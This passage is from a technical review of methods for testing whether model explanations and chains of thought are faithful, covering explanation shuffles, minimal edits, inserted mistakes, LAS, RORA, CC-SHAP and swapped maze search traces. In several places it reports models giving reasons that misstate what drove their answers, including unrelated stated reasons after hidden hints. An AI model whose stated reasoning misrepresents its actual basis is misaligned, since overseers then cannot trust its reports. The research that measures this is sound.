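Pairing a dog on a beach with an explanation about sisters also produces an unusual combination. However, Hooker and colleagues are mainly concerned with researchers who use a model to learn about the world, as opposed to a "model audit", which only summarises how a fixed model behaves. The shuffle is an audit. The classifier does lose accuracy on mismatched pairs, so a drop is not wrong in the way that an estimate of $x_2$'s effect can be. It is still unclear whether we can learn anything from the drop about how the classifier handles normal pairs.

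Hooker and colleagues recommend drawing new values that are plausible given the other variables, training a new model, or ideally both. Here, training a new classifier would no longer test the original one. Drawing plausible values is more like choosing donors on the same topic, which makes the pairs less strange and harder to reject by topic.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also criticize "impossible data", such as retired children, in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They find that even the conditional version of model reliance, which Fisher and colleagues proposed to preserve the links between variables, can create points outside the range of the real data. Their own methods keep the new points realistic, but are designed for numerical variables and would not work directly on sentences.

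### Is the drop caused by the explanation or by the strangeness?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine this problem for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They study methods that remove words from an input to find out which ones matter. The altered inputs are usually *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they do not come from the distribution of the training data.

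A common objection to these methods is that one can't tell whether accuracy fell because the model lost information or because the input was strange. Hase and his co-authors think this objection is too weak. For a single trained model, the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. A model trained so that the altered input was normal would be a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect a measure of importance to reflect what a model has learned from data, but on inputs unlike anything in that data, the prediction also depends heavily on the model's starting weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then replaces each word with a marker for a hidden word. The classifier never saw that marker while learning the task, so its prediction for the marker can't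 reflect anything it learned about sentiment, but that prediction still affects every word's importance score.

When the researchers removed the same words in different ways, the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier differed by up to 10.45 percentage points. They then tried *Counterfactual Training*, which adds to the training data a copy of each input with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. It also changed comprehensiveness scores, which fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points, with one method of choosing the words to remove.

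Shuffled pairs are less strange than inputs full of gaps, because each sentence is still an ordinary sentence. NILE-NS, the version without the extra training, lost only 2 to 3.5 points after the shuffle, so unfamiliar pairs need not cause a collapse. Another classifier might react differently, and two simple checks would help to detect confusion:

- **Train several copies from different random seeds and shuffle the explanations for each.** If the copies are equally accurate on normal pairs but have very different drops, their response to mismatches is probably arbitrary.
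- **Keep the original explanation and add an unrelated one after it**, as in "A dog is an animal. Sisters are women." This input is also strange, but it still contains the right explanation. If accuracy falls about as much as in the shuffle, confusion is a likely cause of both drops.

### Making mismatches familiar without deciding the result

Counterfactual Training suggests including mismatched pairs in the training data so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the model. But these pairs need a training target, and the choice of target largely determines the test result.

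| Training on mismatched pairs | What it teaches | Likely shuffle drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing about mismatches | depends on how the classifier extrapolates |
| score the mismatched explanation below the right one, as in NILE | reject explanations that don't fit | large |
| predict the instance's original label, as in Counterfactual Training | rely on the instance when the explanation doesn't fit | small |

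Keeping the original label makes more sense when only some words are missing, because the remaining words may still support the label and the researcher wants to know which words matter most. In the shuffle, the researcher wants to know how the classifier responds to a mismatch, but training on either target teaches it a response.

Researchers can partly address this problem by training on one kind of mismatch and testing on another. A classifier could be trained with some explanations swapped in from random instances, so that it learns that explanations sometimes don't fit, and then tested with explanations that are on topic but support a different conclusion. If its accuracy still fell sharply, neither the strangeness of mismatched explanations nor a simple topic check would explain the drop well. Researchers can also compare two designs that had the same training on mismatches. That training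 might explain a large drop in both, but it is less likely to explain a difference between them.

### Tasks that force a drop

For language models that reason before they answer, a large drop may reflect the task more than the model. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when an experimenter replaces a model's reasoning with text that does not depend on its content, accuracy falls to a ceiling set by the task, however the model was trained. The ceiling is lowest for tasks that require a long series of steps, each building on the last, because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers.

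On such a task, every model that does well must have a large drop. The drop shows that the model needed what it wrote, but not that a reader can take the text at face value. The program described earlier, which adds 10 to every number it writes down, would lose its accuracy when its explanations are shuffled, just as a program that writes the true numbers would.

The proof does not quite cover the same-label shuffle, because an explanation taken from an instance with the same answer may reveal that answer. The problem also does not arise in natural language inference, where an ordinary classifier does well without explanations. NILE's large drop came from its design and training, not from the difficulty of the task.

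### The model that wrote the explanation

In a pipeline where a generator writes an explanation and a classifier reads it, shuffling tests only whether the classifier uses the explanation. The factors that led the generator to produce that explanation may be quite different from the ones it describes.

Suppose a generator has learned that hypotheses about sleeping are usually contradictions. When the word "sleeping" appears, it selects contradiction and writes "A dog cannot be running and sleeping at the same time." The classifier compares this sentence with the premise and hypothesis and, because it fits them, outputs contradiction. If this happens consistently, the shuffle drop will be large, even though the system chose the label because of one word in the hypothesis and the explanation does not reveal this.

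NILE partly avoids this problem because each of its generators always explains the same label, so none of them chooses a label. But the generators still affect which label NILE predicts, since their explanations for correct labels differ noticeably from those for incorrect ones. The shuffle can't show why the generators produced a sensible sentence for one label and an absurd one for another.

Even when the same language model writes the reasoning and gives the answer, the shuffle tests only how the model responds to text it is given. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on the tasks it studies, models often commit to an answer before they write their reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or added a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and measured how sensitive the answer was to these changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning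 probably didn't determine it. But a changed answer doesn't show that the original reasoning determined the original answer, because the model could have justified an answer it had already chosen and then followed the replacement text when that pointed to a different one.

The shuffle is meant to test only whether the classifier uses what an explanation says. This matters because if the classifier ignores the content, the explanation can't be the reason for the label, however faithful the generator is. But the system's explanations are faithful only if the generator is faithful too, so the generator needs its own tests.

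### An average is not a verdict on one explanation

The shuffle drop also describes a whole test set. When accuracy falls from 91.3% to 35.3%, as it did for one version of NILE, at least 56% of the predictions must have changed from right to wrong. The accuracy figures don't show which ones, or whether the classifier used the explanations for the remaining instances. They show that the classifier is often sensitive to explanations, but not whether to trust the explanation for a particular prediction.

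An experimenter can learn more about a single prediction by testing that instance with many explanations taken from other instances. If 48 out of 50 replacements change the prediction, it clearly depends on having a suitable explanation, but the experimenter still would not know which part of the original explanation mattered. For example, a classifier might base its prediction on only the first half of "A dog is an animal, and dogs like beaches."

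### A shuffled control with only one possible result

A shuffle can also produce a large drop unrelated to the classifier. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained language models on texts in which an explanation comes before a claim that a program can check, such as a claim about whether a mathematical proof is valid. They also trained a small classifier, the *consistency head*, to predict the program's verdict from the model's activations over the words of the explanation.

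Ananthula and Kumarappan's simplest experiments used artificial data with eight possible claims, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Heads trained on the explanations predicted the correct claim every time. As a control, they paired each explanation with a random claim, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 13%. They conclude that the heads use the content of the explanations, since a head that had memorised surface templates would have kept its high accuracy.

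The conclusion doesn't follow, because the control could not have come out any other way. Let $g(r)$ be the claim that a head predicts from explanation $r$, and let $c$ be the random claim that now counts as correct. Each of the eight claims is equally likely to be drawn, whatever the explanation, so

$$P(g(r) = c) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} P(g(r) = k) \cdot \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{8}$$

This holds for any head that reads only the explanation, whether it uses content, templates or nothing at all. The paper's own figures illustrate the point. Without consistency training, the head did worse than guessing when the claims were correct, and the random claims *raised* its accuracy (in percent):

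| Experiment | Correct claims | Random claims |
|---|---|---|
| small dataset | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| larger dataset | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| overlapping vocabulary | 4.7 | 17.2 |

With only 128 or 256 examples per control, all the figures for random claims are within the range one would expect from chance.

A same-label shuffle would not have helped, since it can't change the accuracy of a classifier that reads only the explanation. The experiment with overlapping vocabulary is better evidence. Its templates for different claims shared about half their words, and the trained head was still right every time, so it wasn't relying on the shared words, though it could have memorised the others.

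Another of the paper's experiments has a control that could have failed. It uses FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where the task is to decide whether some evidence supports a claim. Ananthula and Kumarappan kept the claim and swapped only the evidence, so any change in the prediction had to come from the evidence. In a pretrained model, a head with access to both texts was right about 84% of the time on normal examples, but after the swap its prediction matched the new evidence only 34% of the time. In a model trained from scratch, the prediction matched the new evidence 98% of the time. The same approach would suit the shuffle, because a drop has fewer possible causes when the donor has more in common with the instance.

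### Correct activations and irrelevant prose

Ananthula and Kumarappan also trained models to explain short programs and to state facts about them, such as how their running time grows with input size. The heads predicted these facts from the activations over the explanation with an average accuracy of 98.6%. When the researchers swapped the explanation for another, the heads' predictions matched the new one almost perfectly.

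The explanations themselves were useless. A model described selection sort, a method of putting a list in order, as a program that "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." It also gave the wrong running time in that explanation, but the right one in a separate list of facts. In a follow-up experiment, about 18% of the explanations gave the correct running time, fewer than expected from guessing among the three options.

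Both results are possible because a language model's activations over a word also carry information from earlier in the text, in this case from the program itself. The heads could therefore get the right facts from the activations over an explanation that did not mention them.

However, the researchers deliberately trained the models on explanations that belonged to other programs, so the irrelevant prose is partly a product of the training data. They reply that the training for the heads never rewards the model for writing a correct explanation, and that giving this training up to 10,000 times more weight did not improve the text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models trained on good explanations would write bad ones. It does show that a near-perfect score on a test of activations, even one that includes swaps, can accompany an explanation that is plainly about something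 else.

NILE is less exposed to this failure because its classifier receives the generators' explanations as text rather than as activations. Anything the generators contribute must therefore be in the words, where a reader can look for it.

### Is it a fault to ignore an irrelevant explanation?

Even if none of these objections applied, a large drop would not necessarily be a good sign. After the shuffle, NILE did no better than guessing, although it still had the premise and hypothesis. A person who found an irrelevant note attached to a question would ignore the note and answer the question.

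A small drop can be interpreted as the model ignoring the explanation or as it sensibly disregarding a misleading one. Kumar and Talukdar describe NILE-NS as "more robust" to random changes in the explanations, although they presume that it achieves this by using the explanations' form. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* likewise interprets the accuracy that models retain with explanations from unrelated datasets as partial robustness.

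Which view is right depends partly on how the system presents explanations to its users. A system that presents an explanation as one more piece of evidence should ignore it when it is clearly irrelevant. But if the system presents the explanation as the reason for its decision, replacing it with an explanation about something else should change the decision, or the system should at least stop presenting that explanation as the reason.

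A classifier could meet both demands by reporting when no explanation fits. NILE's Independent design scores each explanation separately, so its developers could set a minimum score. If all three explanations fell below it, the system could either decline to answer or answer from the premise and hypothesis alone and say that it had done so. An experimenter would then have to count these reports as well as measure accuracy, because a system that flagged every mismatch and still chose the right label would show no drop in accuracy after shuffling.

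## Follow-up tests that change what the explanation says

The shuffle swaps whole explanations, so it can't show which part of an explanation mattered, or whether a classifier used only the template or only the claim. Researchers can learn more by editing the explanation, measuring what it adds to the instance, or editing the instance and checking whether the explanation changes to match.

### Does content matter when form stays the same?

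An experimenter can separate content from form by putting the same claim into different templates. In these illustrative examples, the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Hypothesis | Explanation | Label its form suggests | Label its content supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs are sitting. | Dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time. | contradiction | contradiction |
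| The dogs are sitting. | Running implies not sitting. | entailment | contradiction |
| The dogs are moving. | Running implies moving. | entailment | entailment |
| The dogs are moving. | Dogs cannot be running and not moving at the same time. | contradiction | entailment |

A classifier that relies on the explanation's form would get the second and fourth rows wrong. One that relates the explanation's content to the pair would get all four right, but so would one that ignores the explanation and reads only the pair. The experimenter therefore also needs edits that support a wrong label, to see whether the classifier predicts that label.

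*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* uses a test of this second kind, adapted from Madsen and colleagues (2024). A model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then minimally edit the explanation so that it supports another label. For example, they might change "Not all dogs are puppies", which supports neutral, to "All dogs are puppies", which supports entailment. They give the model the original question again in a new session, with the edited explanation as context. If the model switches to the label that the edited explanation supports, the model's original explanation counts as faithful.

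This edit is small, but it changes the explanation's form as well as its content. "Not all X are Y" is a typical way to explain a neutral label, so a classifier that detects only the phrase "not all" would also change its prediction. More fundamentally, the model wrote the original explanation after its answer, so the new session shows only that the model can follow an explanation it is given.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* controls form more carefully and tests reasoning that comes before the answer. GPT-5 extracted a model's reasoning and cut it off before any comment on the conclusion, even an informal one such as "This is implausible because ...". GPT-5 then changed as little as possible, for instance by adding a negation or swapping a word, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. Because the edited text kept the style and length of the model's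 own reasoning, a changed answer is more likely to come from the altered claim than from unfamiliar wording.

### Mistakes and paraphrases in chains of thought

Tests like this go back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who argued that no single test could settle whether a chain of thought is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank describe the four they devised:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning short and have the model answer.
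- **Adding mistakes:** insert a mistake, then have the model write the rest of the reasoning again.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning, then have the model write the rest again.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the reasoning with an ellipsis.

Adding a mistake changes an explanation's content but keeps most of its form, while paraphrasing changes the form but keeps most of the content. In a simplified example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model works out 3! as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and the experimenter changes the result to 8. If the model still answers 6, its reasoning counts as unfaithful under this test because the mistake didn't affect the answer.

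*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Lanham and colleagues' study as evidence that chains of thought may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. However, a model that can work out 3! without writing anything down doesn't need to follow a faulty calculation. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that reasoning improved accuracy only marginally in the original study, so the test couldn't show whether a model was relying on its reasoning or on the question.

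A model that does respond to a mistake may be responding only to the stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* tested this on 300 grade-school maths problems with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the reasoning ended with a line stating the answer. Without that line, the same kind of corruption lowered it by only 4 points. The paper also used 60 synthetic problems whose early steps extracted the key quantities and whose last steps did not restate the answer. On these, corrupting the beginning lowered accuracy the most, by 77 points.

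The effect depends on the model. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters often gave that wrong answer. Phi-4 (14 billion) did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B only about 1% of the time.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found little sign of such copying on multiple-choice questions. Removing every sentence that declared the answer made no significant difference on the MMLU-Pro and MedQA benchmarks. When the researchers swapped the answer's keywords for those of a wrong option, accuracy fell, but the model chose that option only 6–8% of the time. Removing more and more text from the end lowered accuracy steadily, which suggests the useful information was spread throughout the reasoning.

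The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A grade-school maths problem has a single number that a model can copy, whereas an argument about a medical question may mention relevant facts in every sentence. Either way, an experimenter can't assume that a mistake inserted into a step tests that step. *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends first measuring accuracy from the question alone, then recording where the reasoning states the answer, and then corrupting every position instead of one.

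### Replacing a whole chain of thought

Some recent experiments replace all of a model's reasoning with reasoning about another problem. They resemble the shuffle, but none of those below required the two problems to have the same answer.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning that open models had written about maths, science and coding questions. They randomly assigned each piece to a different question and inserted it at the start of a model's own reasoning. The model could then continue, so it could abandon the irrelevant reasoning and start again.

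When asked directly whether a piece of reasoning addressed the question, the larger models were almost always right, but their accuracy fell sharply when Yang and her co-authors inserted the same reasoning into the models' own. The researchers read 30 failures of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, from tests where they had inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant chain of reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. With these short insertions, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

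These models lose accuracy because they follow reasoning that doesn't fit the instance to a wrong answer. This is almost the opposite of NILE, which gives a low score to an explanation that doesn't fit. Using donors with the same answer would help to separate the two causes, because a model that followed the donor's reasoning would then often be right, while one that rejected it and guessed would not.

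Yang and colleagues also inserted reasoning about a slightly altered version of each question that kept the topic and much of the form. For example, they changed a question about the value of a degree-5 polynomial at 8 to one about the value of a degree-3 polynomial at 6. Inserting the complete reasoning for the altered question caused some of the largest losses in accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" at the end helped, but accuracy was still at most about half its normal level. The researchers had chosen alterations that changed the answer, so a model that merely copied the conclusion would also have failed.

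*Reasoning that Travels* compares models that may continue the inserted reasoning with models that must answer immediately. Running both versions lets an experimenter distinguish between what a model extracts from the text and what it works out afterwards.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used replacement to rule out another possibility, which they call *invisible reasoning*. A model might reason in its internal activations while it writes, so that the words don't affect its answer. They took 128 chains of thought from each of several models trained on grade-school maths and replaced each chain with five others of similar length. The probability of the model's original answer fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.92, depending on the model and training run, and the fall was statistically significant in every case.

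Matching the replacement explanation to the original on length rules out the simplest version of invisible reasoning, in which any text of the right length would work. But the replacement usually ends with a different result, so a model that only copied the stated number would also show a large fall.

Zhang and colleagues, who swapped written reasoning between multiple-choice questions, also ran the swap on models that had learned to reason in *latent tokens*, internal vectors that take the place of written steps. Swapping written reasoning had lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points. Swapping latent tokens lowered it by at most 3.5 points and changed only 8–23% of answers. Replacing a model's intermediate steps therefore doesn't necessarily hurt its accuracy.

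Researchers have also tried the shuffle on a model that predicts a number instead of a label. *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction* (2026) describes a model that reads a prompt about a DNA sequence and a written rationale, then predicts how active the sequence is. In one type of human cell, the correlation between predicted and measured activity fell from 0.82 to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the rationales across the test set.

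The paper takes this as direct evidence that the rationale is informative, and it is. But like any unrestricted shuffle, it doesn't show whether the model uses the biological argument or only words such as "strong" and "weak". The equivalent of a same-label shuffle would replace each rationale with one from a sequence that has nearly the same measured activity.

### Does the explanation add anything beyond the label?

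Hase and colleagues proposed *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), which measures how much an explanation helps an observer, here a second trained model, predict the first model's output. It is meant to control for label leakage.

Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the first model's output for input $x_i$, and let $e_i$ be its explanation. The observer's prediction is $s(x_i, e_i)$ with the explanation and $s(x_i)$ without it. The gain from the explanation is

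$$g_i = \mathbf{1}[s(x_i, e_i) = \hat{y}_i] - \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) = \hat{y}_i]$$

LAS averages the gain separately for the $n_1$ leaking explanations, which reveal $\hat{y}_i$ without the input, and the $n_0$ non-leaking ones, and gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{non-leaking}} g_i\right)$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. These 900 raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 70% to 66%. The overall gain is 15.8 percentage points, but LAS is only 7 points because it averages the changes in the two groups, 18 and −4, with equal weight, so the larger leaking group doesn't dominate the result.

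LAS gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight as groups. This is a problem when almost every explanation leaks, as in e-SNLI, where the few human explanations that don't leak would determine half of the score. If every explanation leaks, $n_0$ is zero and LAS is undefined, as *RORA* points out. LAS also describes what an observer can do with an explanation, even if the original model made no use of it.

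*RORA* tries to remove the leakage instead of averaging over it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A small model is unlikely to follow an argument, so these words are probably shortcuts.
2. Have another model rewrite those words in several ways, once for each possible label.
3. Train an evaluation model on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.

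The score is how much the explanation raises the log probability of the correct label, compared with a model that sees only the question. The researchers tried this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. One of the questions is about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human explanation says that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The table compares several kinds of explanation. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

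| Explanation | RORA without leakage removal | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| the same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.119 |
| the question and answer combined into a statement | 0.505 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| the answer alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.038 |

Only the full RORA method scores both explanations that contain facts well above the two that just repeat the answer. LAS rates the empty restatement higher than the facts.

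RORA depends on the small model to identify leakage. In e-SNLI, the model might flag "cannot" and "at the same time", but those words also carry part of the argument, and the researchers acknowledge that leaking and useful information are usually hard to separate. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did. This agreement supports using RORA to find informative explanations, but human ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

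### Does the explanation name what drove the prediction?

The tests so far change the explanation, but *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) changes the input. This works for models that write the explanation after the label, where a shuffle can't.

Their *counterfactual test* inserts a few words into the input and looks for cases where the prediction changes. In those cases, the new explanation should include at least one of the inserted words. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicts neutral, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the prediction changes to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't include the colour.

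The researchers trained a T5 model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods found such a failure for 31–37% of e-SNLI test instances, depending on the model's design, and for 49–59% of CoS-E instances. The test covers only predictions that an insertion can change, and a better search would find more failures, so these figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall.

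One of the four designs works much like NILE without its extra training. This design had the highest failure rate on e-SNLI, 37%, but no design was consistently best or worst across datasets and tests. Giving the classifier the explanation as input evidently doesn't ensure that the explanation mentions what changed the prediction.

A failure is not conclusive, because an inserted word may change the label by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and her co-authors think such cases are rare and that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. Passing can also be uninformative, because a model that copied the whole hypothesis into every explanation would mention any word inserted there, whatever drove the prediction.

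The researchers' *input reconstruction test* turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input. For e-SNLI, they used templates to do this. One explanation for a neutral prediction was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". They took the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat" from it. The model labelled this new pair as entailment, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original prediction.

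This test is well suited to separating an explanation's content from its form, because it discards the template and keeps only the claims. A model that had learned to write "just because" whenever it predicted neutral could easily fail. The researchers could build a new input for only 39–45% of e-SNLI instances. About 17–24% of those failed, which is 8–10% of all instances.

The reconstruction test works only on explanations with a predictable structure. Atanasova and colleagues found no way to apply it to CoS-E. In ComVE, the task is to find which of two sentences defies common sense. They replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and 23–40% of explanations failed the test. The new input also lacks details of the original scene, so a prediction may change because context is missing rather than because the explanation gave the wrong reason.

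*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* applies a similar idea to reasoning models by inserting hints into their reasoning rather than into the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers asked the model to explain the change. With the most extreme hints, the models did not mention the inserted text more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

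### Consistent outputs and conflicting metrics

The tests by Lanham and Atanasova compare only outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank regard them as measures of *self-consistency*, not faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to match. A model trained to deceive could also appear consistent. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely.

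Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, needs no edited inputs. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "blue" strongly influences the answer but hardly affects the explanation, the score falls. The method estimates these contributions by hiding different combinations of words and measuring how the output probabilities change. They regard CC-SHAP as a step towards the model's internal workings, but call it a measure of self-consistency.

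The objection doesn't touch the shuffle's narrower question, whether an explanation's content affects a prediction, because experiments on inputs and outputs can answer that.

Even tests that share the name "faithfulness" can give conflicting answers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compares the minimal-edit test with a metric that averages three scores:

- whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions generated from it
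- whether the prediction changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support another label
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information when important words are missing from the input

Across datasets and models, the two metrics gave conflicting results for roughly half of the explanations. The researchers conclude that no single metric should serve as the ground truth.

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. The minimal-edit test gives a yes or no, but the averaged metric gives a number, and only the highest-scoring quarter of explanations on each dataset counted as faithful. If the minimal-edit test passed 75% of explanations, the two would disagree on at least half, even if every explanation that passed the test scored higher on the metric than every one that failed. If it passed 50% and the two were unrelated, they would also disagree on half.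 The disagreement rate alone therefore can't show how far the metrics conflict, but it does show that calling an explanation faithful means little without specifying the test and threshold.

An experimenter should therefore start from the question and choose the test to fit it:

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use content or only form? | put the same claim into different templates | the model may ignore the explanation and use the instance |
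| Does the model follow what the explanation claims? | make a small edit that supports another label | the edit may change the form or the stated answer |
| Does a model need the steps in its reasoning? | insert mistakes, with a question-only control | the model may copy the stated answer or correct the mistake |
| Does the reasoning have to be about this problem? | replace it with reasoning from a donor with the same answer | suitable donors may be scarce |
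| Does the explanation help an observer beyond leaking the label? | LAS or RORA | the model itself may not use the explanation |
| Does the explanation mention what changed the prediction? | insert words into the input | copying the input is enough to pass |
| Are the stated reasons enough for the prediction? | build a new input from them | it needs predictable explanations and loses context |
| Do the same words influence the answer and the explanation? | CC-SHAP | similar influences may come from separate processes |

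## Shuffling explanations in training data and in prompts

In the tests so far, the experimenter changes the explanation that an already trained model reads before it answers. Researchers also shuffle explanations earlier, in the data a model learns from or in the worked examples in its prompt, and then give it a question without a shuffled explanation. These experiments show whether matched explanations help a model learn or perform a task, but not whether it uses the explanation that accompanies the question it is answering.

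A model might learn a lot from matched explanations and later label new instances without using any. Another model might learn the task in a different way despite mismatched explanations, and its performance would show little about how the first model works. The choice of donors also matters here, and none of the studies below reports using donors with the same label or answer as the recipient.

### Human explanations in training data

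In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied models that output a label and then an explanation. Because the label comes first, shuffling the explanations at test time can't change it. Training on explanations can still affect the label, since learning to write them changes the same network that produces it.

The researchers wanted to know whether having to write explanations makes models less dependent on accidental clues. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" is associated with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. Writing any explanation might help, simply by making it harder for the model to overfit. To check this, the researchers shuffled the human e-SNLI explanations among the training instances, so that an explanation no longer explained its input.

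They trained on 1,000 instances, each of which appeared once with only its label and once with its label and an explanation. The table gives accuracy on the SNLI test set without explanations, in percent, and the change in percentage points with each kind of explanation, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | No explanations | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.37 | +0.21 | −4.71 |
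| GPT2-medium | 66.39 | +1.12 | −1.97 |
| BART-large | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| T5-large | 84.03 | +0.26 | −0.67 |

Shuffled explanations lowered accuracy for all four models. If writing any explanation helped, they should have raised it, as matched explanations did. Most of the tests for accidental clues gave a similar result. On pairs that people had edited to change the label, matched explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 1.75 points, and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.11.

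The exception was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on cues such as word overlap. Shuffled explanations raised T5-large's accuracy on HANS by 3.02 points. But without explanations, all four models scored between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing between the two labels, so T5-large's score was still poor after the gain.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the content of the explanations matters. But if they took replacement explanations from examples with any label, the shuffle also changed the form of explanation paired with each label, because the model would often have seen "contradiction" followed by a typical entailment explanation. Shuffling the training explanations only within each label would have avoided this.

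An explanation can also lower accuracy when it is paired with the right question. The same researchers trained models on 1,000 commonsense questions with different kinds of explanation from ECQA. For BART-large, explanations of why the correct answer is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1. Shortening the explanations of wrong options didn't remove the loss, and they were also the least useful kind for the other three models. The researchers suggest that an explanation may need to be about the correct answer to help in training.

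The published shuffling results cover only training sets of 1,000 instances. In the main experiments, which used up to 100,000, matched explanations tended to improve robustness when training data were scarce and often reduced it when data were plentiful. The gap between matched and shuffled explanations might therefore be quite different with a larger training set.

### Traces from other mazes

In other models, the text comes before the answer, so it could help the model produce the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each model had about 380 million parameters. Each training example consisted of a maze with a start and a goal, followed by a *trace* of how a search algorithm solved it, which served as the explanation, and then the resulting path.

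The algorithm, A*, keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to the list and again when the algorithm picks it, together with both numbers. A program can therefore check whether every step in a trace is legal for a given maze.

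For the swapped version, the researchers randomly permuted the traces among 500,000 mazes and kept each maze's correct path after its new trace. Each trace went to a maze from the same generator, but the researchers didn't match the two mazes by start, goal, path or trace length. A swapped trace still looked like an A* search and contained general information about such mazes, but it was unrelated to its new maze.

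At test time, each model received a new maze and wrote its own trace and path. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 mazes solved, for five ways of generating mazes. The first three produce mazes without loops, and the last two produce open, cave-like layouts.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
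| Wilson | none (solutions only) | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, and the one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. With 1,000 test mazes, the standard error of that gap is about 1.7 points, and the paper gives only one run of each Wilson model, so the safest reading is that swapped traces did no worse. Their advantage is much clearer for the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, where the gap on drunkard's-walk mazes was 33 points, and still 21 points when the researchers retrained both models from a different random start.

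The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically began by exploring from a cell that wasn't the start, as if solving a different maze, and then often gave a correct path through the real one. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the path accuracy of the Wilson model with swapped traces to 99.5%, and that of the one with correct traces to 89.6%. The swapped model's traces were still all invalid.

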